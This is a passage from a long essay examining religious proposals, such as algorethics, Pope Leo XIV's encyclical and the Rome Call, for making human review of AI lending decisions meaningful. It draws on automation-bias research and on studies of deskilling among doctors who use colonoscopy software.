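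This proposal would have helped in Detroit, where the police would have had to defend a 96% error rate before making any arrests. But a council vote also confers legitimacy, and a majority may approve a system whose mistakes harm a minority. The vote would at least come after the evidence was public. The proposal wouldn't cover Marta's bank, which has no council to answer to, although a regulator could ask for the same report.

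### Sharing the blame

Catholic moral theology distinguishes two kinds of cooperation in someone else's wrongdoing, as when a servant carries the ladder for a master he knows to be a burglar. Formal cooperation, in which the helper shares the wrongdoer's purpose, is always wrong. Material cooperation, in which he helps without sharing that purpose, may be permissible if his reason is serious enough, given the gravity of the harm and how closely his help contributes to it.

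Applying this to Jonas takes some extrapolation. If his managers know that the software unfairly refuses couriers, and keep him only so that they can say a person decides, they are the principal wrongdoers, even though they have never seen Marta's file. Jonas performs the last act, but if he dislikes the arrangement and signs because he has children to feed, he cooperates materially. A vendor shares the managers' purpose if it advertises a button for approving 50 refusals at once as an easy way to satisfy the rules on human review, but not if it sells a scoring tool in good faith and the bank then misuses it.

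This corrects the pattern Elish describes by assigning blame according to what people intend and contribute, rather than how near they were to the harm. It doesn't excuse Jonas completely, because he still has to do what he reasonably can, such as reporting the problem or refusing to sign the worst cases. If the form has him declare that he has assessed the application, he is also responsible for lying each time he signs without having done so.

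Theologians also ask whether cooperation gives scandal, in the technical sense of leading others to do wrong or to think it acceptable. This concern closely resembles the legitimation objection, because a respected reviewer's signature persuades others that the refusals are fair. A doctor whom patients trust therefore has a stronger reason not to sign than an unknown clerk does.

The doctrine is less useful when nobody knows that anything is wrong. If the managers sincerely believe that the software is fair and that Jonas catches its mistakes, they have no bad purpose for him to share. They may still be negligent for never having checked. Marta also can't learn from the doctrine who must put things right. Leo's account of accountability is more practical here, since he asks who must justify a decision, who can challenge it and who must repair the damage.

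### Which formulas survive?

A fair test of any religious formula is whether Marta's bank could comply with it without changing anything about Jonas's job. The Rome Call's current wording fails this test badly because it requires only that someone take responsibility, and the bank could name Jonas. The phrases "oversight or review", "under human control" and "assist, not replace" have the same weakness, since none specifies how much time or power the person must have.

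The idea of "ultimate responsibility" is worth keeping if the responsibility falls on the people who can change the system, but it does harm if it falls on whoever signs. Pope Francis's rule that decisions must always be left to people can be abused in the same way when quoted alone. It is much safer when quoted with his warning about "de facto" delegation, which describes the trick the bank would be using.

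The bans on delegating medical treatment and lethal decisions also withstand the objection if they apply to what happens in practice. The objection then helps explain how a hospital or an army might break the bans while its records show compliance. It doesn't affect the joint statement on warfare, because adding a reviewer wouldn't satisfy the statement's demand to halt the software. The objection also doesn't affect Leo's judgment that a system which excludes people without any possibility of appeal is already wrong in its design, however well someone uses it.

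The objection gives churches a reason not to accept Jonas's signature as proof that a person has judged Marta's case, though it doesn't count against the belief that a person should judge it.

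## What do religious writers propose to make human oversight real?

A church that doesn't accept Jonas's signature as proof that he used his judgment still has to tell the bank what to do instead. Paolo Benanti, who advised Pope Francis on AI, wants to build ethical limits and a kind of doubt into the software. Pope Leo XIV, in *Magnifica Humanitas*, focuses more on the institutions that buy and govern the software. Neither says much about Jonas's working conditions, such as how many files he must clear in a day.

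### Algorethics

In *Algor-Ethics*, a talk he gave in Rome, Benanti (2018) called for a universal language that would express moral values in a form machines can process. Pope Francis soon adopted the term "algor-ethics". In *Meeting with the Participants in the Plenary Assembly* (2020), he defined it as "the ethical development of algorithms" and cited a speech he had given the previous November to a congress on child dignity in the digital world. Archbishop Vincenzo Paglia read the 2020 address for him on the day the first signatories signed the Rome Call.

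Francis wanted the new discipline to ensure "a competent and shared review" of the ways people bring technology into their relationships. He said that trusting the moral sense of researchers and developers was not enough, and he asked for "intermediate social bodies" that could express the ethical sensibilities of users and educators.

Francis also said that even the most important medical, economic and social decisions now result from human will combined with algorithmic inputs, which makes it harder to understand the "object" of a personal act. In Catholic moral theology, the object is roughly what a person chooses to do. For example, when Jonas approves a recommended refusal, he may be refusing Marta a loan or merely clearing a file, and he might struggle to say which.

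Benanti's version is more technical. In *Algor-ethics to ensure that machines remain at the service of man*, an interview with the Italian Catholic news agency SIR, he says that machines work with numerical values, so algor-ethics must include "tables of values, principles and norms" in a form they can use. According to the Notre Dame-IBM Tech Ethics Lab's *Father Paolo Benanti Explores Rome Call for AI Ethics*, he applied the idea to lending, arguing that a machine that can grant or deny a bank loan must do more than execute code, and that the moral law has to become "computable" for it.

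This need not conflict with Leo's statement that moral judgment "cannot be reduced to calculation", because Benanti doesn't expect software to become a moral agent. In an interview with Agasso (2024), he said that nobody can educate AI morally because it isn't a person, but that other algorithms can restrain it as a kind of ethical guardrail. FAO's *AI Ethics* quotes him as telling religious leaders that "the true expert and bearer of values is man". On this view, engineers write some moral limits into the system and leave moral judgment to people.

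He told Agasso he would build in the values of doubt, mercy, and equity. He described mercy as the capacity not to be determined only by the negative events in one's record. A bank could do something similar by programming its software to ignore a missed payment after eighteen months of punctual ones. Marta would benefit, as would everyone else who met the condition, but a borrower with seventeen punctual months would not. This is closer to an amnesty than to mercy, which normally requires someone to look at the particular person. It could still be a good rule, and Marta may prefer a dependable amnesty to relying on Jonas's generosity.

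### A machine that hands the question back

Benanti's most distinctive idea is to "insinuate" a kind of uncertainty into the machine. When it is in doubt, it would ask a person to validate its decision, and the two would look for the best solution together. He gives no technical design in the SIR interview, but a bank might implement the idea like this:

1. The software estimates Marta's chance of repaying.
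2. It also estimates how reliable that figure is for someone like her.
3. If the figure is reliable enough, the case proceeds as usual.
4. If it isn't, the software makes no recommendation and sends the file to Jonas.

The second step is easy to overlook because a 71% chance of repayment already seems to express doubt. That figure is a prediction about Marta, and it doesn't show how reliable the prediction is. The software may have learned from 10,000 self-employed couriers, of whom 71% repaid, or from seven, of whom five did, and only the second case calls for Benanti's kind of doubt.

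"Validate" is also ambiguous. If the software shows Jonas a refusal and he has to confirm it, his job hasn't changed. He has more reason to think for himself if he sees only that the software can't assess this case, and why.

Referral could make good use of his time. Take 1,000 applications again, with software that gets 100 of them wrong. Suppose it refers 200 files to Jonas, and these contain 60 of the errors. If he catches 60% of those, he corrects 36 and leaves 24. If he also spoils 3% of the 140 cases that the software would have got right, he adds about 4. With the 40 errors in files he never sees, the bank makes 68 wrong decisions. Reviewing all 1,000 files with the same skill would have left 67, so he does almost as well by reading one file in five. (Sixty percent may be generous, since cases that are hard for the software may be hard for Jonas too.)

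All this depends on whether the software's errors are concentrated in the files it marks as uncertain. If the 200 referred files contained only 20 errors, no more than a random sample would, the bank would end up with about 93 wrong decisions. However careful Jonas is, he also can't help the 40 or 80 people affected by errors that nobody sees.

Benanti himself has described conditions in which doubt might fail. During the first pandemic lockdowns, Benanti (2020) wrote about commercial software trained on normal shopping. Within days, toilet paper and face masks replaced phone cases and Lego among Amazon's most popular searches. A company supplying sauces to Indian retailers found that its software's forecasts no longer matched its sales. A system that based investment advice on the tone of the news was likely to give distorted advice because nearly all the news was grim. People had to correct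 such systems.

Software that estimates its uncertainty from past data may report high confidence in wrong answers when the world changes, because it has no past examples of that failure. Benanti concluded that the time had come for an ethical and political assessment of these systems, and that trustworthy machines need an algorethical approach. One of the consultants he cited said that a company needs data scientists who can connect events in the world to what its algorithms are doing. At Marta's bank, somebody therefore has to watch all the refusals together. If fuel prices doubled and couriers began to default, or if a new delivery firm made their incomes steadier, Jonas would be unlikely to spot the pattern from single files.

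### Leo's proposals for institutions

Leo makes his main proposals in paragraphs 105 to 109 of the encyclical. In paragraph 105 he asks for identifiable responsibility at every stage. At Marta's bank, those responsible would have to include whoever chose the past loans used to train the software, the manager who set the cut-off score, and whoever decided that Jonas should clear 240 files a day. The last person is the easiest to leave out, because a staffing plan doesn't look like part of an AI system.

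In paragraph 106, Leo supports slower adoption and independent oversight. A bank could follow this by running the software for six months without showing its output to officers, who would decide as before, and then comparing the results. The bank would learn where the output differed from the judgment of experienced staff before those staff got used to agreeing with it. It would also lose six months of savings, and a competitor that skipped the trial might offer cheaper loans, which is a reason for a regulator to require every bank to run the trial.

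Leo also wants open debate about the values built into AI. For a lender, much of that debate concerns where to set the cut-off for approving a loan. The software refuses Marta at a cut-off of 75% but not at 70%. The lower cut-off lets in more people who will repay and more who won't, so the bank has to decide how many bad loans it will accept to avoid refusing a good borrower, and an engineer has no special authority to make that decision.

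In paragraphs 108 and 109, he asks for communities to have power over the standards, not "mere oversight" afterwards. Francis's intermediate bodies might exercise this power. For example, a couriers' association could argue, before the bank installs the software, that irregular monthly income is normal in the trade and shouldn't count as a warning sign. Once the software is running, it can only complain about individual refusals.

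Leo's paragraphs correct a weakness in algorethics. After the Hiroshima meeting in 2024, the Holy See Press Office called for algorethics "by design". This is sensible engineering advice, but it can leave the important choices with the designers. Benanti's answer in the SIR interview was to bring in certification bodies and to ask whether companies should turn their "black boxes" into transparent "crystal" ones. A certifier can check whether software meets a standard, but somebody must still choose the standard, and Leo addresses that choice. His approach resembles Ben Green's proposal to put the main check before the purchase, though Leo bases his own on subsidiarity.

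The most useful phrase for someone in Marta's position is in paragraph 164, where Leo wants decisions to be "understandable, contestable and subject to oversight". OQ could not understand her score because SCHUFA withheld the factors behind it. A bank could explain its decision and still ignore the applicant's reply, so decisions must also be contestable.

The table matches the proposals to the reasons why approval becomes a formality. The last column gives what a bank would have to add.

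| Failure | Proposals that address it | What the bank must add |
|---|---|---|
| Too little time | Benanti's referral of doubtful cases; Leo's slower adoption | A limit on files per officer |
| Opaque advice | Benanti's transparent boxes; Leo's "understandable" decisions | Reasons that Jonas can check quickly |
| Fear of overriding | Leo's responsibility at every stage | Protection for officers who overrule in good faith |
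| No appeal | Leo's "contestable" decisions | A person with time and power to change the result |
| Standards set elsewhere | Francis's intermediate bodies; Leo's community power | A say over the cut-off before it applies |

Other religious proposals mostly fit into the same categories. The Pontifical Academy for Life and FIAMC demand that physicians be able to explain AI advice. This makes doctors responsible for a system's opacity, even though they can't explain a system whose maker keeps its workings secret. The Jewish and Christian coalition's Moral Compass project, which plans to develop assessment tools, is closer to Benanti's certification bodies.

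### Do these measures change how people judge?

Engineers and psychologists have tried several comparable measures, and the results are mixed.

The most common demand in religious documents is for explanations. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on protecting people from manipulative chatbots, summarises five studies with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the advice took less effort than solving the problem alone. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about effort. An explanation such as "income pattern indicates elevated risk" would therefore help Jonas little, because he would have to go through Marta's whole account to check it. "Deposits fell below €900 in March and August" is better because he can check it by looking at two months, and he could then ask her what happened in August.

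Evidence may help more than argument. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes an experiment in which people relied less on a language model's wrong answers when it listed its sources, and felt more confident in their own answers. But the dermatologists in the trial by Chanda and colleagues usually gave up a correct answer when they believed a source supported the software's wrong one. The two results are compatible, because people can use a list of sources to check an answer or take the list as a reason to stop checking.

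The same paper describes an alternative called evaluative AI, in which the system gives evidence for and against each possible outcome and recommends none. Marta's file might show her new punctuality and low debts on one side and two weak months on the other. This is closer to Benanti's picture of a person and a machine seeking a solution together than a verdict with a confidence score is. But the software still selects the evidence, and it can't list a delivery contract that nobody has entered.

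Researchers use the term cognitive forcing for interruptions such as requiring reviewers to make their own judgment before seeing the AI's advice. According to *AI Watchdog*, these interruptions reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do, at least in one-off decisions. But three measures of this kind failed to reduce bias when 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent, particularly among participants who didn't much enjoy effortful thinking.

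That failure matters because predicting violence is much closer to the work of Francis's judge than most laboratory tasks are. It also shows that someone required to write down an answer may still lack good reasons for it. A reviewer with no basis for her first guess may sensibly abandon it when the software disagrees. Jonas would be in that position if he wrote "approve" after glancing at a file that omitted the contract.

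There is weaker evidence that merely stating uncertainty helps. The 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that telling people how confident the AI was made no significant difference to how well the person and the AI did together. This casts doubt on whether a bank would improve decisions by only adding "confidence: low" to Jonas's screen. It casts less doubt on Benanti's proposal, which sends doubtful cases to a person who has to work them out.

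More time doesn't solve the problem by itself either. The experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* gave up correct judgments about as often without time pressure as with it. Reviewers may use much of the extra time to find reasons to agree.

### Better questions and better information

Dividing a decision into separate questions looks more promising. A court may issue a default judgment against someone who never replied to a lawsuit, but only after checking that the claim meets certain legal requirements. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested people who made these checks with and without AI. Those without it did worse than the AI on every requirement. Those with it caught most of its wrong recommendations, and they gained more from its good advice than they lost by following the bad. On most requirements, people with AI did better than the AI alone.

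One likely reason is that each requirement gave the reviewer something definite to look for, such as whether a document was in the file. Part of Jonas's work is like this, such as checking whether the software has read Marta's tax return correctly, and he will probably be good at it. But he can't expect the same help in deciding whether a 71% chance is good enough for a woman who needs a van to keep her job, because that question gives him nothing definite to look for.

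Information from outside the software helps some reviewers and misleads others. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, reports that judges followed a pretrial risk tool 70% of the time in the first randomised trial, which found no overall effect. It also describes a study of 62 judges. Those who did better than the algorithm were less likely to release defendants charged with violence against an adult. Those who did worse were more likely to jail people with an address in another state, though this was a poor predictor of misconduct before trial.

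Sixty-two is a small number, but the study shows that a bank would have to find out how its loan officers would use more time and freedom. One officer might learn about Marta's contract from a phone call, while another might notice her accent. More time and freedom would improve the first officer's decisions and could make the second's worse.

Better software can also make the reviewer worse. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) describes earlier research on recruiters who were "falling asleep at the wheel". The more experienced ones benefited from lower-quality AI, but did worse than inexperienced recruiters with higher-quality AI. If the bank buys an excellent system, it should therefore expect to work harder to keep Jonas attentive, even though its managers will feel that they hardly need him.

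The bank also can't always tell whether a measure has worked. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that this oversight covers fundamental rights as well as accuracy. The supplier of a hiring system might define fairness by a statistical formula, while European discrimination law depends more on context and a judge's sense of the case. A reviewer who departs from the formula may be biased or may be right about the law. The bank can test Jonas with files that have two digits swapped, because everyone agrees on the correct figure, but it can't test whether he treated Marta fairly in the same way.

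### What Jonas's bank would change

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) offers a method for planning oversight that starts by writing down the task, its risks, and what the software does. In its hiring example, an AI scores recorded interviews from 0 to 100, and one risk is that it rates some applicants as less suitable than they are. Marta's bank could list almost the same risk for borrowers. It would then have to admit that Jonas's job is poorly designed to catch the error, since he sees little besides the score.

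In a better routine, Jonas might first read the file without seeing the software's recommendation. He calls Marta if something is unclear, then writes down his view and his reason for it. Only then does he see the recommendation and the evidence for it. If the recommendation differs from his view, he decides, and he doesn't have to write a longer justification for overruling the software than for following it.

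This might take ten minutes a file, so the 240 daily applications would need five officers working eight-hour days. If an officer costs the bank €60,000 a year and works 220 days, Jonas now costs about €273 a day, or €1.14 an application. Five officers would cost €5.68 an application.

The bank could save money by letting the software approve loans and sending people only the proposed refusals. But Jonas would then know the software's recommendation as soon as a file reached him, so he couldn't judge the file first. The bank could hide the recommendation by mixing in some files the software had marked for approval. Adding 16 such files to 80 proposed refusals a day would give two officers 96 files, enough to fill their day at ten minutes a file. A third officer could hear 12 appeals at 40 minutes each. The three officers would cost €3.41 per application, €2.27 more than Jonas costs now.

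An extra €2.27 is trivial on a van loan of €12,000, but it is about 0.75% of a €300 overdraft, and the bank would probably pass it on to borrowers who have little money. Marta would also wait longer for an answer, and 144 approvals a day would go out without anyone reading them.

The bank would have to spend money beyond staff pay to learn whether the refusals are correct. It could lend to a few randomly chosen applicants whom the software recommended refusing, and see how many repaid. If one of them defaulted on a €12,000 van loan and the bank recovered half the money, it would lose about as much as it pays for a month of Jonas's time. Without a test like this, the bank would not know whether the three officers it pays improve its decisions.

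The software alone is cheaper and sometimes more accurate. When it is more accurate, the religious case for spending the extra €2.27 has to rest on the value of having someone consider Marta before the bank refuses her. A bishop who makes that case should be willing to say that borrowers will help pay for it.

### Caseloads and the courage to overrule

None of these religious proposals limits an officer's caseload. A pope can't be expected to set one limit for every institution, since a number suited to overdrafts would not suit asylum claims. But Pope Leo made sufficient time for moral judgment a criterion in war, and he could apply the same principle to civilian work. Institutions would then have to show that their officers have enough time to read what they sign.

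The other large omission is protection for staff who overrule the software. Leo's demand for identifiable responsibility could make matters worse for Jonas if he were the easiest person to identify. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests a better condition, which its field calls tracing. A system's actions must be traceable to a person who understood the system and could influence it. The manager who set the cut-off meets that condition for most refusals, but Jonas doesn't. The book also treats oversight as a problem of organisational design first and screen design second.

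Catholic social teaching could fill both gaps. Leo XIII defended workers' associations in *Rerum Novarum*. A union of loan officers could bargain for a daily limit and for a rule against penalizing officers for reasonable overrides that turn out badly. The union would be defending Jonas's interests, but Marta would gain too.

### Principles without penalties

Algorethics has reached companies mainly through the Rome Call, which they sign voluntarily. On the day of the first signing, Fortune (2020) predicted that people would criticise it as vague, impractical and lacking enforcement, as they had criticised other ethical charters. The Next Web's *Vatican's AI ethics plan lacks the legal restrictions it needs* (2020) soon objected that the Call encourages "new forms of regulation" without proposing any mechanism, and that it doesn't restrict risky technologies such as facial recognition. It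 placed the Call among initiatives that critics accuse of "ethics washing", or adopting ethical principles to deflect criticism and delay laws.

Religious people have made the same complaint. AI and Faith, a multi-faith group, compared the Call with statements from more than 30 other organisations and found it one of the briefer and less explanatory ones. Its reviewer wrote that the Call leaves out accountability and specifies no consequences for signatories that violate its principles. The Call does include responsibility, but that doesn't ensure accountability, because a bank can name a responsible director who never has to answer to anyone outside the bank.

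Stanford Law School's *Trust Without Teeth* (2026) judges documents like this by what would change if every institution faithfully adopted them. It concludes that a proposed bill of rights for AI in European healthcare would give patients a charter but not "a cause of action", meaning grounds to sue. Marta would be in the same position if her bank signed the Rome Call. OQ got further because she could rely on the General Data Protection Regulation, which is law.

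Defenders reply that the Call was not meant to work like a law. An unsigned web page about the Rome Call quotes Benanti as saying that it is "not about evaluation or compliance" and that it offers something of value to those who freely accept it. In Rome Call for AI Ethics' *Speeches*, Archbishop Paglia says the aim is to build a movement that will draw in public institutions, charities and industry. When the software company Salesforce signed, Monsignor Renzo Pegoraro argued on the Rome Call for AI Ethics website that a company of its kind can put ethics into the "DNA" of AI from the design stage. Regulators usually get involved after that stage, and the Church has no power to fine companies such as Microsoft.

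This is a fair defence of the Call as a first step, but a less convincing reason for the public to trust the signatories. Rome Call for AI Ethics' *The Call for AI Ethics was signed in Rome* (2020) quotes John Kelly of IBM as saying society will trust AI more when people "see it being built on a foundation of ethics". But people can't see how a company builds its software, only a signature and a photograph with an archbishop. Trust based on those would greatly benefit a company that had changed nothing.

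Francis had partly conceded the criticism on the day of the signing. In the address that Paglia read, he warned against relying on developers' moral sense and named law as one of the Call's three coordinates, along with ethics and education. Leo goes further and demands independent oversight. So the Call's defenders have no religious reason to resist outside checks.

Even a voluntary Call could require each signatory that claims human review to publish how long its reviewers spend on a refusal and how many planted errors they catch. A bank would be embarrassed to report that its reviewers spend only two minutes on each refusal, and Marta could check the figures before deciding where to apply.

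## Does regular reliance on AI advice weaken moral judgment?

Jonas learned to assess borrowers before the bank bought its software. A test with planted errors would show how well he judges now, but not how well he will judge after five more years of reading recommendations. The bank also couldn't learn anything from the test about Lena, a trainee who starts next year and will never have handled a loan without the software.

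This is awkward for religious texts that accept advice but object to delegation, because they assume that whoever receives the advice can judge it. An argument from virtue ethics puts that assumption in doubt:

1. People acquire prudence by deciding cases and learning from the results.
2. Advice that settles most cases leaves them few to decide.
3. So people who rely on it gradually lose prudence, or never acquire it.
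4. Without prudence, they can't tell good advice from bad.

If this is right, decision support can turn into de facto delegation without anyone changing the rules.

### Learning by deciding

The philosopher Shannon Vallor made this argument about armies in *The Future of Military Virtue* (2013) and later extended it to social media and care robots. She called the danger moral deskilling, by analogy with machinists whose skills lost their value when factories bought automatic tools.

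Vallor starts from Aristotle's view that people acquire virtues by habit. A child becomes honest by telling the truth many times, at first with an honest person's guidance. Eventually she learns whom to tell, when, and how much. Virtue takes more than this skill, since a skilled person might act well only when it benefits her. But someone who lacks the skill will fail to do good even if she sincerely wants to.

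Approving a machine's decisions exercises fewer skills than making them. Vallor describes operators who might supervise hundreds of armed robots and have a fraction of a second to veto an attack. She writes that they may have less discretion than air traffic controllers, though we may imagine them as judges with the wisdom of Solomon.

She also asks where good supervisors would come from. A person is fit to overrule a decision only if she has made many similar ones and had her mistakes corrected. An army could choose its first supervisors from officers with that experience, but those officers will retire. Marta's bank has the same problem, because Jonas can draw on his earlier work when he doubts a recommendation and Lena can't.

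Vallor grants, for the sake of argument, that robots like Ronald Arkin's might use force better than the best-trained soldiers. She still thinks people would lose something valuable if their moral skills faded, much as they would if nobody could make furniture by hand any more, however good the factories were. This argument will persuade only people who already value moral skill for its own sake. Her practical argument is more widely persuasive. Sound rules, she says, can't prevent disaster if nobody is left who can apply them "in morally expert ways".

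She says that whether a technology deskills people is an empirical question, and that computers have freed many office workers from filing and copying to do more demanding work. In the 1920s, people feared that the telephone would ruin our capacity for moral interaction.

The first step of the argument needs a qualification, because practice can also make people worse. If Jonas spent ten years distrusting applicants with foreign surnames, he learned to do it faster without becoming wiser. Vallor says that expertise requires corrective feedback, and lenders get little feedback about the people they refuse. The bank should find out whether the old job taught good judgment before regretting its loss.

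### The pilot's habit

Brian Patrick Green (not the Ben Green who studied human oversight policies) directs technology ethics at the Markkula Center of Santa Clara University, a Jesuit institution. He develops Vallor's idea with examples from aviation. He writes that autopilots could technically fly a plane from takeoff to landing, but airlines and pilots use them only for the uneventful parts of a flight so that pilots stay practised at the difficult ones. He thinks morality is similar. Most of us avoid stealing without thinking about it, but we need moral skill when we are under pressure to do wrong or face a complicated case.

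For Marta's bank, this would mean letting the software handle the easy loans and leaving the hard ones to Jonas, as in Paolo Benanti's proposal for referring doubtful cases. But an easy case can become hard without warning. The crew of Air France Flight 447 got into trouble while cruising over the Atlantic, the part of a flight that pilots leave to the autopilot. Lena might also need to work through a few hundred easy files before she could recognise what makes a file hard.

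Brian Patrick Green lists several ways in which AI could lower people's moral capacities, including distraction, misinformation and technology that treats adults like children. He also admits that laws already spare people many moral choices, and that specialisation frees them for more complex work. He quotes Peter Maurin, co-founder of the Catholic Worker movement, who wanted a society "where people find it easier to be good". That ideal conflicts somewhat with the argument from practice, because people who seldom meet temptation get little practice in resisting it, though few would want more temptation for that reason.

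Writers on the military disagree about how technology would weaken moral skill. Güneysu (2026), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without Moral Restraints*, follows Vallor in arguing that autonomous weapons will make soldiers slack, and that armies will then lose virtues that soldiers normally acquire by repetition on the job. Hovd (2023), in *Tools of war and virtue*, disputes Vallor's account, arguing that technology is more likely to cause ethical deskilling by changing what institutions can do than by stopping individuals from developing good character.

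Hovd's point also applies to banks. Jonas might remain as wise as before while the bank loses the means to act on what he notices. Before the bank used the software, an officer who thought it was misjudging couriers could raise this with a colleague who had the authority to change the lending guidelines. If the bank has since abolished that colleague's job, training Jonas in prudence won't restore it.

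### Dependence in the Catholic texts

*Antiqua et Nova* contains most of the premises for an argument that dependence on AI damages prudence, but it doesn't connect them. It says in paragraph 39 that only human beings can discern with prudence. In paragraph 46, it asks people who use AI to avoid becoming "overly dependent on it for their decision-making", but the reason it gives there is that society already relies heavily on technology, not that dependence damages prudence.

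In paragraph 67, on work, the dicasteries warn that current approaches to AI can "deskill" workers, put them under automated surveillance and confine them to rigid, repetitive tasks, even though its promoters advertise the opposite. They are concerned here with workers' sense of agency and capacity to innovate. Jonas would recognise the description, but workers can lose skills at work without their moral character getting worse.

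The dicasteries come closest to Vallor when they discuss schools. They warn that extensive use of AI could erode students' ability to perform some skills independently (para. 81), and that many systems "merely provide answers instead of prompting students to arrive at answers themselves" (para. 82). They also fear that children used to chatbots may come to see teachers as mere dispensers of information. Their description of teachers as mentors who guide students' moral growth resembles Vallor's remark that a beginner needs a virtuous person to learn from.

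Pope Leo XIV makes the connection more directly in *Magnifica Humanitas*. In paragraph 100, he warns that relying on AI can weaken people's own judgment, and in paragraph 140 he asks that they learn when not to use it. This is good advice, but Jonas can follow it more easily than Lena can. Knowing when to put the software aside takes prudence, so people need some prudence before they can protect it. Somebody else may have to make that choice for beginners, as a teacher does when she bans calculators from a lesson on long division.

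Charles Ess, who writes on the ethics of digital media, worries about "no-skilling", in which a generation never acquires the virtues. This may be harder to notice than losing a skill in adulthood, because people who never had the skill have no past ability to compare with.

### The pastor's own study

Southern Baptists have applied the argument to their own work in more detail. In its 2025 guide for churches, the ERLC imagines a group of pastors who are starting churches while working other jobs. One uses AI to outline Bible passages and gather resources. Another knows a pastor at a different church who preaches AI-drafted sermons after only light editing.

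The ERLC calls it generally "unwise and unethical" to let AI replace the work of preparing a sermon. It says pastors do best to use AI after they have finished their own research and exegesis, the close interpretation of a biblical text. Its reasons are that God changes the preacher while he studies, and that a congregation suffers when its pastor hasn't engaged deeply with the text.

In the improved routine, Jonas would likewise read Marta's file before seeing the recommendation, but he would do so to reach a better decision about her. The pastor studies first to become a better pastor, so the rule would still apply if the software wrote better sermons than he did.

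The ERLC's guide is stricter with a seminary student who, overwhelmed by his reading, has AI summarise theological books. It says he should not rely on the summaries, partly because people early in their training don't know what they are missing. It suggests that he slow down his studies, which would take him longer and perhaps mean paying another year's rent. The guide also describes teenagers who have never written a school paper without AI, and suggests that their youth pastor begin by asking why they use it.

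Southern Baptist leaders returned to the subject in the *Brentwood Statement on Artificial Intelligence and Christian Ministry* (2026), from Lifeway, the denomination's publisher. The presidents of the denomination's seminaries supported the text. The statement tells Christians to avoid "outsourcing the formative aspects of the work of the ministry" but doesn't list those aspects. It allows ministers to use AI for brainstorming, research, writing and editing if they do so wisely, but forbids them to replace counselling, personal discipleship or mentoring with it.

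Their stated reason for this last rule is that AI systems are impersonal, so the rule protects the person who comes for help. The word "formative" suggests a second reason, which is the effect on the minister. A pastor who spends an hour on a letter to parents whose baby has died may learn something about what to say to grieving people that he will need at the next funeral. He learns nothing comparable from drawing up the car park rota. A minister could therefore ask of any task whether doing it himself would change how he treats people afterwards.

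### Doctors without their software

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel that may become cancerous. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, reviews a study of four Polish centres that introduced software in late 2021 to mark suspicious spots on the screen. The researchers compared unassisted examinations from the three months before the software arrived with unassisted examinations from the three months after.

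The 19 doctors were experienced, each having performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the software was introduced, they found at least one adenoma, a common precancerous growth, in 28.4% of 795 unassisted examinations. Afterwards, they did so in 22.4% of 648 unassisted examinations, a drop of about a fifth. Rogelberg (2025) reported that Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, was surprised by the result and suspected that overreliance on AI was partly responsible.

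A possible explanation comes from a separate eye-tracking study that Zhou mentions, in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance when the software was on. Perhaps doctors who get used to waiting for the software's mark stop searching the whole picture.

But the Polish study has serious limits. The patients before and after differed in some respects, and although the researchers adjusted for this, other differences may remain. They didn't report how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which can strongly affect how much doctors find. The average number of adenomas per examination also fell, from 0.54 to 0.43, but that difference could be due to chance. And three months is a short time to lose a skill that these doctors had built over 28 years on average. They may have become less attentive without becoming less able, in which case the bank could expect Jonas to recover quickly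 if it switched the software off.

Two other studies found no decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI software, then with it, then without it again. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 28.3% of patients in the first phase and 27.2% in the last. For less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software, then fell to 36.3% without it. After adjustment for differences such as patients' age, their last figure was not significantly different from their first, so there was no clear sign that they had learned from using the software.

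These results don't rule out deskilling. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error is wide enough to include a drop of roughly five percentage points. Some of the less experienced doctors also did very few examinations in the last phase, and one did only 14.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed one Japanese hospital for three years after it put detection software in half its examination rooms. The study covered 4,712 colonoscopies by 53 doctors (*Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al*, 2026). Detection without the software did not decline. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas kept improving even in the rooms without it, while weaker ones showed no significant change. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, welcomed the result but noted that the research team included developers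 of the software and that none of the doctors were beginners.

*Augmentation or erosion?* found only one study with direct evidence on deskilling, the Polish one. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* also considers a trial that found no deskilling and calls the research inconsistent, which is the better description.

Evidence on reasoning is less direct. Zhou cites a 2025 study that recorded people's brain activity as they wrote essays and found the least neural engagement in those using ChatGPT. This shows that they put in less mental effort while using it, as people do with a calculator. It doesn't by itself show that they would write or reason worse without it.

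### Would moral skill decay in the same way?

None of these studies measured moral judgment. A doctor who misses a polyp has failed to see something, and a colleague can check by looking again. A loan officer who judges Marta badly may have read every figure correctly but failed to notice that her livelihood was at stake, or noticed and not cared, or cared and been afraid to overrule the software. Only the first of these failures looks much like missing a polyp.

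Moral skill may last longer than technical skill because people also practise it outside work. The Polish doctors examine bowels only at work, but Jonas settles quarrels between his children, keeps or breaks promises, and decides whether to lend his brother-in-law money. But being a fair father doesn't teach him how to interpret a bad month in a courier's accounts. If moral skill is partly specific to a job, he could remain a decent man and still lose the part of it that matters to Marta.

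A loss of moral judgment would also be harder to detect. The Polish hospitals could compare detection rates, but banks have no agreed measure of wise refusals. Australian National University's *TWCF Project Description* asks whether "moral automation" will diminish moral skill, and treats this as an open question for philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists. It asserts that in other areas, automating a task diminishes people's skill at it, but the colonoscopy studies suggest that this claim is too strong.

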